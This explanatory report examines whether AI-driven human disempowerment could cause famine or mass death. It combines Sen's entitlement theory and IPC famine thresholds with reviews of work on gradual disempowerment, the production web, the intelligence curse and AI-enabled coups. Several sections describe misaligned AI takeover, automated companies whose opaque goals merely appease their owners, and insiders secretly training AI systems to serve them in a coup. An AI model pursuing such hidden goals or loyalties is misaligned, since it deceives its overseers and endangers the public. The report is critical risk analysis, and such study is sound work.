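# When AI-driven human disempowerment could lead to famine and other mass harm

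## What disempowerment is and how famines happen

In AI-driven human disempowerment, most people lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them, and AI systems or the few people who control them gain it. Writers on AI safety and economics discuss disempowerment mainly as a consequence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human workers in all tasks. Some think people who lost power this way would eventually lose their food too, while others picture a population with plenty to eat but no say in anything. The disagreement is partly about AI, but a good part of it is about hunger, which economists and aid agencies were studying long before AGI became a concern.

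### Losing power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". According to the paper, economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also depend on human work, so an economy or government that neglects basic human needs for long enough collapses. AI that did the work instead would end this dependence on people and also weaken their ability to steer.

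Economic power is the ability to direct production by earning, spending and owning. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States and pay for labour around 60%. The economy therefore largely produces what people want, and people largely pay for it by working. A population has lost economic power when its purchases no longer shape what firms produce and its strikes would not stop production.

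Ordinary people hold military power mostly because armies and police forces are made up of people. Soldiers come from the population, and they can refuse to fire on it or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Everyone else can revolt as a last resort. Automated forces would not refuse to fire, and with good enough surveillance they might stop a revolt before it began.

People have political power because they can vote, and also because the state needs taxes, officials and a public that mostly obeys without being forced to. They could keep the vote and still lose political power if the politicians they elect have no real control over the AI systems that run the administration, or if those in power can ignore an election without consequences.

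In all three areas, power depends on leverage, the ability to harm the interests of those in charge by striking, voting, refusing orders, withholding taxes or rebelling. One kind of leverage can substitute for another. Many pensioners have no work to withhold and could not fight, but they still have food, partly because they vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Economic powerlessness alone is therefore ordinary. This report is about the case in which nearly everyone loses every kind of power.

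Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or gain wealth but lose their share of influence. For example, people might receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces, and some decades later receive 120 of 10,000. They would be twice as rich, but their share would have dropped from 60% to 1.2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

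Hardship is part of the definition of absolute disempowerment, so anyone who starts by assuming absolute disempowerment has already assumed most of the answer. It seems better to assume only that people have lost their leverage, and to require an argument for each further step, from lost leverage to unmet needs and from unmet needs to mass death. Kulveit and colleagues take these steps rather quickly. They reason that disempowerment would be global and permanent, that human flourishing takes substantial resources, and that extinction or something like it could plausibly follow. But flourishing takes far more resources than survival, so people might lose the means to flourish and still have enough to survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which have no influence over the systems that feed and house them. Those cattle are still fed despite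 being powerless, though only for as long as the farm has a use for them.

The question is whether people would starve, or die in large numbers in some other way, if AI systems left most of them without economic, military or political power. The likelihood of disempowerment is a separate question. Someone who gives it a one-in-a-hundred chance can still believe that it would kill nearly everyone if it happened.

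### How people get food

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) gave an influential account of how people can starve without any food shortage. The book begins by defining starvation as "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat." This is different from a country not having enough food, which is only one of many possible causes of starvation.

Sen uses "entitlement" to mean the food that a person can lawfully obtain. A peasant is entitled to the rice he grows, and a labourer to the rice she can buy with her wages. Owners can sell or let property, and some people live on transfers, meaning income or food that they receive without working or owning anything, from a state, a charity or conceivably an AI system. When Sen works out who would starve, he counts pensions and unemployment benefits as entitlements because people have a legal claim to them,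 but he leaves out charity. This distinction could matter little for people without power, since a legal claim is worth something only while somebody enforces it.

Sen calls what a person owns, including the capacity to work, the person's endowment. People face starvation when they cannot use their endowment to get enough food. This can happen because the endowment shrinks, as when a family loses its land or its animals die. It can also happen when the endowment stays the same but can be exchanged for less food than before.

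Some invented numbers show how. A farm labourer earns 80 rupees a day and rice costs 20 rupees a kilogram, so a day's wage buys 4 kg. Her family needs 2 kg a day and spends the rest of the money on other things. Then the price of rice quadruples to 80 rupees, while the wage stays where it was. A day's work now buys 1 kg, half of what the family needs, and once they have spent their savings and sold what they can, they starve. The harvest may have been normal and the shops may be full. In slightly simplified notation, Sen's formula for the most food that a member of one occupation can obtain is

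$$F = q \times \frac{w}{p}$$

where $q$ is the amount of work she sells, $w$ the wage and $p$ the price of food. In the example $F$ falls from 4 kg to 1 kg, and the family's trouble begins as soon as the price passes 40 rupees.

Her neighbour, who grows enough rice for his own household, eats as before because he doesn't have to buy his food. A labourer who finds no work is worse off than both of them. Her $q$ is zero, so $F$ is also zero, and a lower rice price won't help her unless the rice is free. This is why predictions that AGI would push down wages and employment are relevant to hunger.

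The price could quadruple after a normal harvest if other groups grew richer and bought more food, which is one of the causes Sen gives. Economic growth can therefore starve people whose incomes have not risen. AI systems would not eat the rice, but, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, they could bid for the land, energy and raw materials used to produce it. That would also raise the price the labourer has to pay.

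Nobody in the example breaks the law. The shopkeeper owes nothing to people who cannot pay, and the police will stop them if they try to take the rice. In the Bengal famine of 1943, Sen writes, the state protected full food shops while people died outside them.

A country's wealth does not by itself prevent famine. Sen credits the absence of famine in developed countries to social security. He thought that without it, unemployment as high as Britain and America had when he wrote would have caused widespread starvation, and possibly famine. He doesn't quantify this judgement, and families and charities might have filled some of the gap. But average income can be high while some people have no income at all, so even if an economy run by AGI were many times richer than today's, people without work might still be unable to eat.

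The entitlement approach has limits, several of which Sen lists himself. It covers lawful ways of getting food, not looting. That omission was tolerable for his cases because most recent famines had occurred in societies where the law still functioned. It matters more here because property law might not survive a transfer of power to AI systems, and what people legally owned would then be a poor guide to whether they would eat. The approach also explains starvation better than death, since epidemics cause many famine deaths, and in some famines most of them.

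### What counts as a famine

Sen distinguishes starvation, which is going without adequate food, from famine, which is an outbreak of starvation that causes widespread death. Famines mostly come from a sudden collapse in what some group can eat. Consumption that is always low, or that declines slowly, often doesn't end in famine. So a slow loss of human power might bring decades of worsening hunger without famine, or decades of comfort followed by a collapse.

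Governments and aid agencies now identify famines with a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which a partnership of UN bodies and other agencies maintains. According to the partnership's fact sheet, IPC (2024), an area is in famine when it meets three conditions:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five suffer from acute malnutrition;
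- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day, from outright starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, a guide from a famine early-warning network, explains that surveyors measure malnutrition by comparing children's weight with their height. The threshold for deaths among children is higher, at 4 in 10,000 a day, according to UN News (2024). Analysts classify a famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear data on all three conditions. They classify it "with reasonable evidence" when they have clear data on two and good grounds for thinking that the area also meets the third. The severity is the same in both cases. A household can be in "catastrophe", the most extreme category, even if its area is not in famine. The partnership only classifies famines; governments or international agencies usually make the formal declarations.

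At two deaths per 10,000 people a day, a city of a million would lose 200 people a day and about 7% of its population over a full year. The same rate across the world's roughly eight billion people would mean 1.6 million deaths a day. Famines have been far more local than that. The IPC lists four confirmed cases from 2011 to October 2024, one in Somalia, two in South Sudan and one in Sudan, with deaths in the tens of thousands. A disempowered humanity could therefore suffer many famines by this standard and still be far from extinction.

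Applying the thresholds also requires someone to collect the data. In October, UN News' *Sudan* (2026) reported on a survey of two camps for displaced people in South Darfur, where 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished. Both figures are above the famine threshold, and death rates were high, but the committee that reviews famine classifications did not have enough survey data for a full analysis. If those in power had no interest in measuring hunger, a famine could begin and end without anyone classifying it.

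Mass death could also have other causes. In a violent seizure of power, AI-controlled weapons or an engineered disease could kill people who have enough to eat. People also need medicine, clean water and, in cold places, heating, and a person who depends on insulin will die without it well before they would starve. Sen's analysis applies to these goods about as well as it does to food, since people get them by the same means, but it explains little about deliberate killing. These losses also make one another worse. According to WHO's *Africa* (2026), a World Health Organization statement on the Sudanese crisis, 37% of the country's health facilities had stopped functioning, and malnourished people are more likely to develop severe cholera and measles.

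### Why the food stops, and who could restore it

People like the labourer's family may go without food because they cannot pay for it. Food is for sale in such cases, so money solves the problem, whether it comes from wages, property or a government cheque.

People can also go hungry because those who hold the food withhold it. A government can cut off rations or turn back relief convoys, and an army can besiege a town. Money does little to help the hungry if the holder won't sell to them, and this obstacle remains until the holder relents or loses control of the food.

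Food may also stop being produced or delivered if farms, fertiliser plants and ports shut down or are converted to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy devoted to AI might fail to maintain the supply chains humans need to survive, because producing for people would no longer be profitable. Such a failure could begin with producers abandoning customers who cannot pay, but it would be much harder to reverse than a famine in which food is available and people cannot afford it. People with new income can buy stored food within a week, but their money cannot quickly restore farmland that has been built over with data centres.

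These failures tend to occur together. UN News reported that in Sudan in October 2026, drought had wiped out crops, cereal prices were set to keep rising, and two trucks working for the World Food Programme had come under fire. It is still useful to distinguish the failures, because an argument that AI would cause one of them may not be a reason to expect the others.

It also matters who or what holds the power that people have lost. Possibly no person or machine controls the whole system. AI systems might run competing companies and governments, each giving its AI more authority because its rivals have done so. People could then go hungry even if nobody wanted them to, and perhaps nobody could prevent it.

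Power might instead lie with a few humans, such as a head of government whose army no longer needs soldiers, or the owners of the companies that run the AI. They could order that everyone be fed, and the outcome would depend on whether they cared to or had some other reason.

The remaining possibility is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend) seize effectively all power. Whether people had enough to eat would then depend on what those goals were and whether living humans advanced them, obstructed them or made no difference.

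Each of these arrangements could in principle lead to any of the failures of food supply, but to some more easily than others. Competing organisations could price people out of food or let farms fall out of use without anyone deciding to, whereas turning back a relief convoy requires a person or AI system in a position to give the order. Power could also change hands, for example if a ruler who relies on AI systems to govern lost control of them. The people he had been feeding would then depend on what those systems did next.

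## The view that competition would crowd people out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, released in January 2025 and later published as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML) argues that people could lose power, and eventually their food, without any person or AI system planning it. The paper explains in detail how people would lose influence, but covers how they would then go hungry in only a few paragraphs.

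### How people would lose influence

The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that depending on their citizens made states more responsive to them. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend the vote. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and their rulers can keep power by paying off the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence about political influence and do not say whether their citizens are worse fed.

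A similar argument concerns culture. Ideas have needed human audiences, so an ideology that killed off its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an ideology going without human believers.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, made the general point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

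Competition would make people unnecessary. Suppose two freight companies use AI to negotiate contracts. At one, a manager spends an hour checking each contract, while the other lets the AI sign within a second. Customers move to the faster company, and the slower one has to drop the check or close, though neither company set out to exclude people. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in most industries, and also between states, since a country that kept human officers and officials in charge might fall behind its rivals. Companies can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social security contributions for people and have to follow safety rules that don't apply to software.

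Many economists would answer that people can always find work at some wage, because even a superior competitor gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks employing people might be more trouble than it is worth. He compares them to 12-year-olds, whom companies would not want to employ even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that machines might eventually do any job for less than it costs to feed a person. A later section examines economic models of how low wages would fall.

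This part of the argument seems strong if AI could do every job better and more cheaply, since companies have often adopted cheaper methods of production. But competition may not defeat every attempt to restrain it. Many countries ban child labour even though it is cheap. Kulveit and colleagues reply that costlier rules create stronger incentives to evade them, and that countries which gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind those that didn't. They also doubt that governments would stay independent enough to restrain companies. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes, and AI companies would have far more to spend. Governments could instead tax those companies and support everyone else, though people would then depend on the state for their income.

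### Why well-behaved AI might not prevent it

Even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted, the freight companies would still drop their human checks, because their owners would rather drop them than go out of business. All the owners might prefer that every company keep the checks, but no single company could bring that about. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that society could drift away from what people want even while each AI system correctly pursued the goal it had been given.

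People could ask their AI systems to warn them and suggest a way out. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is the biggest reason for hope, but he sees two problems with it. People may foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. Governments and companies may also refuse to let ordinary people have AI that acts fully in their interests. A government that feared protests could keep the most capable systems for itself and give the public versions that won't help people organise.

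The coordination problem is more plausible for some harms than for others. One of Duvenaud's examples is clickbait, which people keep watching even though they regret it. Losing access to food is much worse, so people would presumably try much harder to stop it. An agreement to protect farmland might need to include only the few governments with the most powerful AI, and nuclear-armed governments have so far avoided destroying one another.

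However, people would have to act while they still had leverage, and they might see little reason to at that point. Kulveit and colleagues expect that growth and apparent prosperity could hide the loss of influence. If food became scarce only decades later, people would understand the danger but have no way to respond. The argument is therefore strongest if people lose their leverage during a period of prosperity, long before food runs short.

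According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He uses "doom" to mean the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen even if everyone were fed, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk of famine.

### Who would own the machines

The main objection to the argument is that companies have owners. If AI systems made a company enormously profitable, its shareholders should become very rich, and they could spend the money on food or anything else. Most people might still lose their power, but it would pass to shareholders, or to rulers able to tax or seize what the shareholders own, and those people could decide whether everyone else ate.

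In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen asks why the future would not be decentralised, with plenty of human ownership and many checks and balances, and he doubts that AI systems in rival countries would collude against people. Mowshowitz replies that competition would crowd people out even without collusion. He argues that owners who insisted on approving decisions would lose to owners who let their AI act alone, so more and more owners would give up control. He adds that some people would deliberately set up AI systems that nobody controlled.

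Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise them, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. They also cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people would become too weak to defend their property rights. In an essay they cite, Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

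These replies are convincing about control, but people can keep an income without it. Someone with a pension fund has no say in the companies it invests in, and usually couldn't explain what they do, but still receives a pension. An owner who no longer understood an AI-run company could go on collecting dividends in the same way. Owners would go hungry only if they also lost the money, because someone took it, the law stopped protecting it, or AI systems came to own most things. The paper mentions these possibilities but doesn't show that any of them is likely. The English aristocrats lost influence to richer rivals but didn't starve, so they are an example of relative disempowerment.

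Competition might still ruin generous owners slowly, if those who spent money on people grew more slowly than those who reinvested everything. A simple calculation suggests how strong this effect would be. Suppose that all owners earn the same rate of return, that one of them spends a fraction $c$ of her income on feeding people, and that her rivals reinvest all of theirs. By the time each rival's wealth has multiplied by $G$, hers has multiplied by $G^{1-c}$, so relative to a rival's her wealth has changed by a factor of

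$$\frac{G^{1-c}}{G} = G^{-c}$$

If she spends 5% of her income while her rivals become 10,000 times richer, she ends up with about 63% of their wealth but is about 6,300 times richer than when she started. Even if she gave away half her income, she would have 1% of their wealth but be 100 times richer than when she started. Giving reduces her influence but doesn't make her poor. This assumes that her property is safe. If her richer rivals could take it from her, falling behind would be far more dangerous.

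The objection is weaker for people who own nothing. They would depend on what owners or governments chose to give them, and those who could afford to feed them might not do so.

### From lost influence to lost food

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which people might struggle for basic needs in a rich economy. The first is that AI-run companies could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a hectare of wheat earns a farmer $500 a year, and a company offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. If enough farmers accept such offers, food prices rise, and workers whose wages AI has also pushed down struggle to afford food.

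The mechanism is sound, but whether it would cause starvation depends on how much land and energy the AI-run companies would use, and on whether food prices would rise faster than the incomes people still had from property or transfers. The paper doesn't estimate either of these. Even a small rise in food prices would be disastrous for the poorest people, though most others would only be inconvenienced.

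The second way is that companies could stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. A fertiliser factory has to pay for its buildings and machinery however little it sells. If many people can no longer afford food, farmers buy less fertiliser, and at some point the factory closes or switches to a more profitable product. Farmers who could still pay would then have nowhere to buy it, so the shortage would reach people who had not lost their incomes. According to the paper, prices might first rise for goods that take a lot of physical resources to make, and some necessities might eventually become effectively unavailable. Goods that mostly take thinking to make, such as entertainment, could meanwhile become very cheap.

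However, companies usually keep serving customers who can pay unless they have a better use for the same resources. This second mechanism therefore mostly depends on people having already lost their incomes, or on AI-run companies outbidding them for the resources that farms and factories need.

Finally, people might no longer be able to follow or influence economic decisions, because markets had become too fast and complicated. This wouldn't make anyone hungry by itself, since most people today already have little idea how their food reaches the shop. But it would make mistakes harder to correct, because people might not know why food was getting more expensive or whom to press for a change. The paper describes something similar in government, where laws written by AI for other AI systems could become impossible for citizens to understand. A hungry person might then be unable in practice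 to claim food they were legally entitled to.

The argument's biggest gap is that food is cheap compared with everything a very rich economy could produce. If feeding everyone took 5% of today's output, it would take 0.05% of the output of an economy a hundred times larger, assuming that food had not become much more expensive to produce. By the formula above, owners who spent 0.05% of their income on feeding people would be less than half a percent behind their rivals by the time those rivals had grown 10,000 times richer. Feeding people would therefore hardly put anyone at a competitive disadvantage. People would starve only if food became enormously more expensive, or if those with the means to provide it were unwilling to do so or lost control over how their wealth was used.

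Duvenaud does offer a reason why a society that could easily feed people might choose not to. He told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to keep one "legacy human" alive might support millions of virtual beings, and that these might seem more sympathetic and even morally superior. Feeding people could then come to look irresponsible, and arguing for their special protection could come to be seen as prejudice, or even become illegal. This is very speculative. Societies would have to care a great deal about the virtual beings and very little about people who were already alive, even though feeding those people would barely reduce the number of virtual beings they could support.

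### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more physical route to mass death in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web.

In the first version, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and find that it can replace most of the managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can make everything they need. They replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Ordinary people do well for a time, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the companies legally, since the main test in the story's competition law is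 whether consumers are worse off.

By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out or are destroyed, and everyone dies.

In other versions engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate and keep up with the companies. Countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. Critch changes these details to show that competition to produce more leads to the same result regardless of who takes which step. In the fastest version, automated organisations become popular partly by building robot-run farms that feed a large part of humanity for free, and then they cover the Earth with factories. If something like this happened, people being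 well fed early on would be weak evidence that they would be fed later.

In Critch's story, unlike the one about the farmer with the solar panels, money wouldn't save anyone. Once the farmland and water were gone, shareholders and rulers would die along with everyone else. The ownership objection is therefore especially strong here, since the owners would have every reason to stop their companies. Critch's answer is partly that the companies no longer do what their owners want. He writes that their real goals are opaque results of training that rewarded productive business practices, and that even their board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. That makes the story plausible, but it also makes it partly about misaligned AI, so it gives less support to the claim that competition would kill people even if each AI system did what its owners wanted.

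Critch returned to the subject in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), this time with an explanation that holds even if AI obeys its users. He divides industry into a machine economy, which builds and maintains machines, and a human economy, which serves people and includes agriculture and healthcare. He expects the machine economy to grow and displace the human one until people die out, a process he calls industrial dehumanisation.

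The division also suggests that supply chains would fail only in part. Critch puts utilities, freight, construction and manufacturing in the machine economy, so AI-run companies would maintain much of the electricity and transport that farms also need. They might abandon farming itself and the industries that serve only farms. People would then need land, seed and fertiliser, and access to the remaining power and transport.

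In this account, the process continues because some of the owners accept it. Critch expects 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, because they care more about their own goals, think only of the short term, or believe that AI should replace humanity. They could direct obedient AI systems accordingly, and he expects them to gain power as the process continues, until they die too. He estimates about a 50% chance of human extinction by this route, plus a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die as a result. In his forecast, the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

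Critch doesn't derive these probabilities from a model. He bases his estimate of how many people would accept extinction largely on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept it. Developers may not be typical of the people who will own farmland or run governments. Even if they were, at least nine people in ten would still object to dying, and many of them would have obedient AI of their own. The minority would have to become powerful enough to override them, and Critch says little about how that would happen.

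## The view that rulers would stop needing people

A small minority could override everyone else if it commanded AI that obeyed it. In this view, the AI works as intended, and the danger comes from the few people who give it orders, such as a head of government and his circle or the owners of the largest AI companies. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks worries about controlling AI have distracted people from asking who would control those in charge of it. Unlike any single company in Kulveit and colleagues' account, these rulers could feed everyone by ordering it, but they might have no reason to do so.

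### Why rulers look after people now

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether those in power stay there, by voting or threatening revolt.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, and as a result she later pays $300,000 more in tax. The education is worth the money to the government even if nobody in it cares about her. If AI can do her job better and more cheaply, she may earn nothing and pay no tax, and the government gets nothing back. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to roads, wages and unemployment benefits. Many parents might still want a human teacher, but their preference wouldn't give anyone in power a reason to pay for one.

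Governments would get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise until states depend on AI as some now depend on oil. They think people would fare worse than in oil states, whose record is mixed, because oil runs out and somebody has to pump it. A state that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind its rivals, though paying only for food would hardly slow it down. They forecast that most people would live on charity at best, and at worst would get no help and be unable to earn even a subsistence wage.

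For this conclusion to hold, people would have to lose their political influence as well as their value as a source of tax revenue. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they expect the incentives to prevail eventually. One of their examples, taken from a paper by MacInnes and colleagues, is ancient weaponry. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons would resemble bronze if only a few people could afford or control them.

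People might also keep their jobs and lose their leverage anyway. The blogger Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, considers an economy in which AI does the essential work and people are employed as podcasters, fitness instructors and personal chefs. If they all went on strike, the factories and the army would carry on as before. He summarises who has power in a formula:

$$\text{Power} \iff (\text{Violence} \lor \text{Work}) \land \text{Coordination}$$

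A group has a say in how it is governed if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but could rarely coordinate. Soviet citizens were literate and did essential work, but the state watched and censored their communications. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but Borretti thinks the French keep their leverage because workers in the other 20% can still bring the country to a halt.

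Borretti admits this is hard to test, since a country could stay democratic until AI took over the last essential jobs. But if he is right, low unemployment would be poor evidence that people still had power.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A president who wants to clear a square of protesters has to give the order to a minister, who passes it to a general, whose officers tell their soldiers to fire. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the protesters. Every past ruler has needed such cooperation from many people and could lose it by asking for too much.

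*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could seize power without the cooperation of many other people. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and these might behave normally in the ministries and armies that bought them until he needed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons and break into computers. Only the first requires the plotter to hold high office already.

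*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns that a dictator could build a police force and army of robots and drones to put down uprisings. It also points out that a cyber-attacker may be able to take command of an automated army, not just disable it. A ruler's hold on such an army might therefore be less secure than it looked, but a takeover of this kind would only give everyone else a different ruler.

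These arguments explain how someone could seize and keep power, but not why that person would then let people starve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power isn't enough to establish catastrophe, and that one also has to show how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it.

### How far armies and police still depend on people

The economics blogger Noah Smith predicted in *Drones are about to upheave society in a way we haven't seen* (2014) that ordinary people would lose their power once robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry. The war in Ukraine has since tested part of this prediction.

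Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) quotes a frontline report that very few infantry are in forward positions and that they now suffer a smaller share of the casualties in many Ukrainian brigades. Most units have a platoon, company or battalion of ground robots. However, these robots require more skill and training, and fog, wind and rain seriously hamper drones. The US Army is ordering a million drones to equip its soldiers, so it evidently expects to keep using soldiers. In *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, the economist DeLong (2026) endorses a newer claim by Smith that armies with drones now wear down armies without them, but adds that nobody has a sound doctrine for wars in which both sides have drones.

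Drones have so far changed what soldiers do, but armies still need operators, mechanics and officers, who can refuse orders. People could nevertheless lose much of their leverage long before an army was fully automated. If a ruler needed 200,000 soldiers to control a country and drones reduced that to 5,000, he could pay the 5,000 very well and choose them for their loyalty, perhaps from a single region or ethnic group. But each of them would matter far more than an ordinary soldier did, and a few dozen technicians might be able to ground the whole drone fleet.

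The evidence about police is thinner and mostly concerns surveillance. Carvalho cites work by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases help quell it. The systems make protesters easier to find, but people still have to arrest them. In Borretti's terms, the systems weaken coordination, which may be enough, because a government that can prevent crowds from forming needs fewer officers willing to fire on them.

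Fighting another army is also harder than controlling unarmed civilians. A force that would lose to Ukraine's brigades might still be able to guard warehouses and close roads, which is most of what a ruler would have to do to keep hungry people away from food.

### Neglect

A ruler could let people die without wanting them dead. As wages disappeared, the government would lose the taxes on them, and if it no longer needed its citizens, it might cut food subsidies and clinics to save money. People who depended on the clinics would die first, and unemployed people with no savings, land or family to support them would starve later.

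Carvalho describes how this might happen even without a hostile government. Today, a wealthy family that owns a car factory sells the cars and spends the profits on food and on wages for cooks and gardeners, paying tax at several points. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household. It would then pay ordinary people nothing, and it would buy and sell so little that the state would find little to tax. He thinks the elite would then have no material interest in anyone else's welfare, and that the population could be "left for dead, or worse". He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

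The few people still able to earn something might do it by pleasing the rich. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, the journalist Woodhouse imagines people competing to offer the rich company or menial service, and thinks those who failed would not survive.

Neglect is the easiest of these outcomes to reach because it requires only that the ruler be indifferent. It would still involve some action, since hungry people would try to take food or farm unused land and somebody would have to keep them out. The ruler could order this as routine protection of property, much as the state did in Bengal in 1943, without thinking of it as a decision about who lived. If he protected nothing outside his own estates, people with access to farmland might be able to feed themselves.

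Ending support within a few months would be much more dangerous than letting it shrink over fifty years, because nobody would have time to move, plant crops or organise relief.

### Food as punishment

A ruler could also use food to control people. Suppose most people in a country buy their food with a monthly payment that an AI system sends to their phones. After a protest in one district, the ruler has the system suspend payments there until the district hands over the organisers. He doesn't need troops to surround the district, and the rest of the country may never find out.

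Carvalho describes something similar, but with access to AI instead of food. Once companies and individuals depend on the leading AI models, those who control the models can punish people who disobey by cutting them off. They could also secretly make a victim's AI work badly, which would be hard to prove. The same could happen with food if AI ran the payments, shops and deliveries.

Unlike neglect, deliberately withholding food requires a motive, and a ruler who no longer needs people may not have a strong one. Rulers punish people to make them do something or stop doing something. If people can no longer work for a ruler or threaten him, he gains little from their obedience. He would also have to keep feeding those who obeyed, since the threat of starvation gives people no reason to obey if they will starve anyway.

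For both reasons, this seems most likely while people still have some leverage and the ruler is trying to take it away. It could kill much of the population of a rebellious region. It is less likely to kill nearly everyone, unless the ruler is vengeful or AI makes starvation so easy to impose that he uses it to punish trivial offences.

### Removal from land

A ruler may want the land people live on even if they have nothing else he wants. He might evict the residents of a farming district, or have them killed, to make room for solar plants or mines. Those evicted would starve if they had nowhere else to grow food and no money to buy it.

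*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) offers some evidence on when rulers choose killing. Its model of conflict predicts mass killings mostly where society is divided into opposed groups, natural resources bring in large revenues, labour produces little, and institutions limit how unequally the revenues can be divided. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirmed the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds.

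Killing people who produce little costs the killers almost nothing because, unlike killing productive workers, it destroys little income. The condition about sharing matters because if a group is owed revenue in proportion to its size, its rivals gain by making it smaller. Suppose mines bring in $100 billion a year and the law divides the money equally among ten million people, so that each gets $10,000. If one group killed a million members of another, each survivor's share would rise to about $11,100.

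AI could make two of these conditions more extreme by generating enormous revenues and making human labour nearly worthless. It wouldn't necessarily divide people into hostile groups. The condition about sharing may not apply either, because a ruler with an obedient robot army could stop paying people, which is easier than killing them and saves as much money. The study supports the claim that valuable resources and unneeded workers are a dangerous combination, but it doesn't show that an all-powerful ruler would kill people.

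Peter Frase's book *Four Futures* describes a future he calls "exterminism", in which the rich no longer need workers and the poor are "merely a danger and an inconvenience" (quoted in Szetela's review). Frase assumes that an ecological disaster has made resources scarce. Without that scarcity, the rich would have much less reason to get rid of the poor.

Oxfam's *Book Review* highlights a comparison that Frase borrows from the economist Wassily Leontief, who wrote in 1983 that workers could be displaced as horses were by the engine. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21.5 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. But sixty years is much longer than a horse lives, so owners could have caused most of that decline by breeding fewer horses. A human population that nobody needed might also shrink over generations without mass death, and people, unlike horses, decide for themselves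 whether to have children.

### What a ruler would have to control

All of this assumes that the AI obeys the ruler and not the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. An army with that training might decline to starve a district, as a conscientious officer would. It would offer less protection against neglect, because cutting a welfare budget is usually legal, and so is guarding a warehouse. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the law. (AI that disobeyed its ruler for reasons of its own would be a different danger.)

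There must also be nobody else willing and able to protect people. A foreign government might admit refugees or send food, and a rival faction might promise rations in return for support. How likely such help is depends partly on how expensive powerful AI is. Carvalho thinks that if AGI were cheap enough to run anywhere, every country could have its own and the leading AI companies would lose much of their power to coerce. That would help people in countries with decent governments, but people under an indifferent ruler might be no better off, since cheap AI would make their work just as unnecessary.

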